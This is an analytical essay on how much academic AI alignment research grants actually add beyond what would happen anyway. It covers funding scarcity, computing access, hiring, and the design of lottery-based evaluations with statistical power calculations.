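General research money has become harder to win in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but that it made about 20 per cent fewer new grants. Its success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent. The shortage is uneven. Among 57 American computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. A professor in one of the richest departments probably has a much better chance of replacing a lost grant than one in a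 poorer department, even if they are the same age and have published equally well.

Scarce funding may also make it easier to change what professors work on. Allen and Taufer point out that professors who need grants for promotion may reasonably pursue what funders will pay for instead of what they think is most important. A call for alignment proposals could attract such professors for a modest amount of money. It could also attract people who mainly reframe their existing work in their papers' introductions, which is a reason to judge whether researchers changed topic by the work they did.

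#### Computing

Most academics have far less computing power than AI companies. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. This is enough to study small models, but not to train or closely examine the largest ones. UK AISI offers the Alignment Project's winners computing power for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". For some projects, this computing power may add more than the cash, because a university that could cover a student's salary often couldn't supply the machines.

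It isn't clear how much research improves with more computing power. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers whose researchers had more computing power tended to receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing, reaches the more sceptical conclusion stated in its title. A correlation between computing power and citations would be weak evidence anyway, because strong groups attract both. Hao and colleagues also found that computing power correlated with national research funding, so the effect of computing power alone is hard to isolate.

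Some alignment projects need hardly any computing. Bergemann and Morris's work on rules and incentives is largely economic theory, and a thousand GPUs would probably not speed it up much. Other projects can get computing from public sources. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of the national computing resources that Allen and Taufer examined. Established professors at these universities are therefore the most likely to find a substitute for a funder's computing credits.

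#### Students and staff

Money for a postdoc adds nothing until the professor hires one. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier work finding that 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI go straight to companies. The usual university salary is too low to compete with the pay at a large AI company, so an advertised post may stay empty for much of a two-year project. A grant with a generous salary might solve this, but the professor might also use it to hire somebody away from another alignment group, which would raise the professor's own output but add very little to the field.

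The same applies to people whom the grant keeps out of industry. If a PhD graduate would otherwise have built advertising software, the grant adds nearly all of their alignment work. If they would have joined a company's safety team, it adds only the difference between what they do at the university and what they would have done at the company.

That difference might still matter. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the shift of AI research into companies has already affected which safety questions researchers study, and that research without an obvious commercial use will always struggle to compete for company funding. If so, a funder could get more additional work by supporting questions that companies have little reason to answer than by supporting those their own teams are already working on.

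#### The professor's time

Allen and Taufer argue that time is as scarce as money, because professors have to write proposals, manage budgets and report on grants as well as teach. An alignment professor with no spare time may make room for another grant by doing less work on existing ones, so the total amount of alignment work hardly changes. The grant is more likely to increase that total if it buys the professor out of teaching or pays a capable postdoc to run the project.

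AI research tools may change these limits. A professor who can ask an AI system to write code and run experiments depends less on finding a student, but needs more computing and still has to decide what to test and whether to trust the results. Money for computing would then become more useful relative to money for junior staff. Refused applicants would also find it easier to do a cheap version of the project themselves, which would raise a₀ and reduce additionality. This is speculation, and the effect probably differs a lot between a mathematical project and one that needs thousands of experiments.

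### The case for low additionality

Established professors have more ways than most people to pay for work they want to do. They can use another grant, ask a company, share a colleague's student or wait for the next competition. Work good enough to win an AISI competition that funded fewer than one application in 13 would probably interest another funder.

The way funders choose projects makes this problem worse. Researchers are much more likely to answer a call that resembles their earlier work, so people already in the field are probably overrepresented among applicants. Panels then favour feasible projects by teams with relevant experience. A professor who has already done half the work can write a convincing plan for the rest and start within two weeks. These criteria are a sensible way to avoid failed projects, but they also favour projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

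The large number of applications to the Alignment Project doesn't show that professors needed the money. The first stage asked only for statements of up to 500 words, and a professor with three other grants could reasonably spend a few days on that even if their research would go ahead without the grant.

### The case for high additionality

Most of a professor's existing funding is restricted to particular projects, so even a well-funded professor may have no money for alignment research. A grant to study image recognition, for example, generally can't be spent on research into deceptive AI systems.

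Professors also bring an existing research group, experienced collaborators and students who are choosing a thesis topic, which a new researcher can't. The first professor to move into alignment may also make the subject respectable to colleagues. Studies of publications wouldn't measure most of these benefits, but it is also hard to show that they occur.

The argument is strongest for people from outside the field. If AISI hadn't funded Bergemann and Morris, it seems unlikely that an ordinary economics funder would have asked them to work on controlling AI. But many economists have become interested in AI, and Bergemann and Morris may have been among them before they heard of the call. It's unclear from the announcement whether the grant changed their plans or paid for a plan they already had.

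These two arguments mostly concern different professors. The argument for low additionality fits those who already work on alignment and have several sources of money for it, while the argument for high additionality fits those whose other money can't pay for alignment and who would otherwise have worked on something else. It would help a lot to know how many grant winners belong to each group, and what share of refused projects went ahead within two years. If three-quarters did, on a similar scale, it would be hard to argue that the grants were essential. If almost none did, it would be hard to argue that additionality is low, unless the refused projects were simply worse.

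Until someone collects these facts, a reasonable guess is that additionality is low for a well-funded alignment professor and moderate to high for a newcomer who changes subject because of the grant. The guess about newcomers is less certain, because the people who need the least persuasion to switch are the most likely to apply.

### What alignment funders have published so far

AISI announced its first 60 winners in February 2026, so it is too early to judge most of their work. Each winner must submit a final report on findings and deliverables, which AISI will use to check whether they did what they promised. These reports won't cover refused applicants, so they can't be used to estimate additionality.

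Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, partly to learn how much demand there was. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* calls the programme "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding". The call covers computing costs, projects of 6 to 24 months and start-up packages for new academics, among other things. Counting the proposals of the quality the funder is looking for would show how many people want such money, but not what they would do without it.

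The closest evidence comes from training programmes for people who want to work in AI safety, and it is weak. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that LASR Labs says 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that Talos gives a figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83 people). According to the post, neither programme had published an impact report, and the numbers appeared in recruitment posts and a donation appeal. Programmes that do publish reports, such as MATS and ARENA, give more modest figures and discuss their limitations.

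These percentages don't measure a programme's effect. If 60 per cent of rejected applicants also went into AI safety, a programme with a 70 per cent placement rate would have raised participants' chance of doing so by at most 10 percentage points, and perhaps not at all, since it presumably picked the stronger applicants. Most participants are also at the start of their careers, so we would learn little about professors even from a good study of these programmes.

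### How a funder could find out

A funder can learn a lot about how additional its grants are from what similar applicants do after it turns them down. Most alignment funders already receive the names and proposals they need for this, so they only have to keep those records and follow up on the applicants.

The funder should store every reviewer's score, the final ranking and any decision that departed from it, because gaps in such records weakened the MRC study. If a fund has several partners that each use their own criteria, there may be no single cut-off, so a researcher would also need records of which partners considered each proposal and why they declined.

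AISI could compare its 60 winners with the 41 finalists it did not fund. It could read the finalists' papers without their cooperation, and people who didn't know who had won could judge which papers were about alignment. Two years later, AISI could use a short survey to find out whether each project went ahead, when it started and who paid. It would get better answers if it asked all applicants to agree to this when they applied.

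The comparison would be small. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level. The smallest effect it can then detect, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 0.57

If the standard deviation of alignment papers over three years is 3, this is an effect of about 1.7 papers. The comparison could therefore detect a professor moving most of their group to alignment, but it would probably miss an effect as small as the F32 fellowship's 0.19 standard deviations. Adjusting for the review scores would weaken the comparison further, because the scores help determine who wins.

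All the finalists also spent several weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher. If this led some of the rejected finalists to do more alignment work, the comparison would understate the effect of the call as a whole, though not the effect of the grants themselves.

**Recording other funding and plans.** The alignment form asks only about other money for the same project. It would take little effort to ask for more:

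| What to record before the decision | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| All current grants and gifts, with end dates and permitted uses | Whether other money could pay for the work |
| Other pending applications for the same project | The chance of a replacement |
| Papers and preprints from the past three years, and how many concern alignment | What the applicant would work on anyway |
| Staff already hired and experiments already under way | Whether the project had started before the call |

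Applicants asked what they would do without the grant will understate their alternatives if they think their answers affect their chances. The funder could keep the answers from the panel and use them only for evaluation, but then it couldn't use them to choose grants. A compromise would be to show the panel verifiable facts, such as current grants and earlier papers, but not the applicant's prediction of what would happen after a refusal. The funder could later compare those predictions with what refused applicants did to learn how accurate such predictions are.

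Drawing lots among near-equal proposals would deal with selection bias better than any adjustment for scores. Suppose a panel has 101 finalists and money for 60 grants. It funds the best 40, rejects the weakest 21, and draws lots for the last 20 grants among the 40 in between, which it can't separate. The winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance, and the funder gives up little quality, because the panel couldn't tell which of these proposals were better.

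One such draw could detect an effect of only about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people on each side, or nearly nine rounds of that size. Controlling for earlier alignment papers would reduce the number needed on each side to about 90 if those papers had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. The most practical approach would be for several funders to run similar draws, ask the same questions and pool the results.

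Testing whether the effect differs between two equal groups, such as professors already in alignment and newcomers, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The difference could be large, though, and if the effect on newcomers were one standard deviation greater, about 65 people with grants and 65 without would be enough. The funder should draw lots separately within each group, so that neither group gets most of the grants by chance.

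Some losers would probably reapply and win, because AISI lets refused applicants submit a revised proposal in later rounds. The fair comparison is therefore between everyone who won the original draw and everyone who lost it, whatever happened to them later. If 30 per cent of the losers later received the same kind of grant, the funder could divide the difference in output between the two groups by 0.7 to estimate the effect of getting a grant at all.

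A lottery would measure what grants add for their recipients, but not what they add to the field by freeing other funders' money. Measuring that effect would also require looking at the applicants those funders rejected.

A funder could also randomize what winners receive. It might give more computing to a random half of the winners who could use it, or money for an extra student to a random half of the professors. Every winner would still get a grant, and the results would show which shortage is holding academic alignment groups back.
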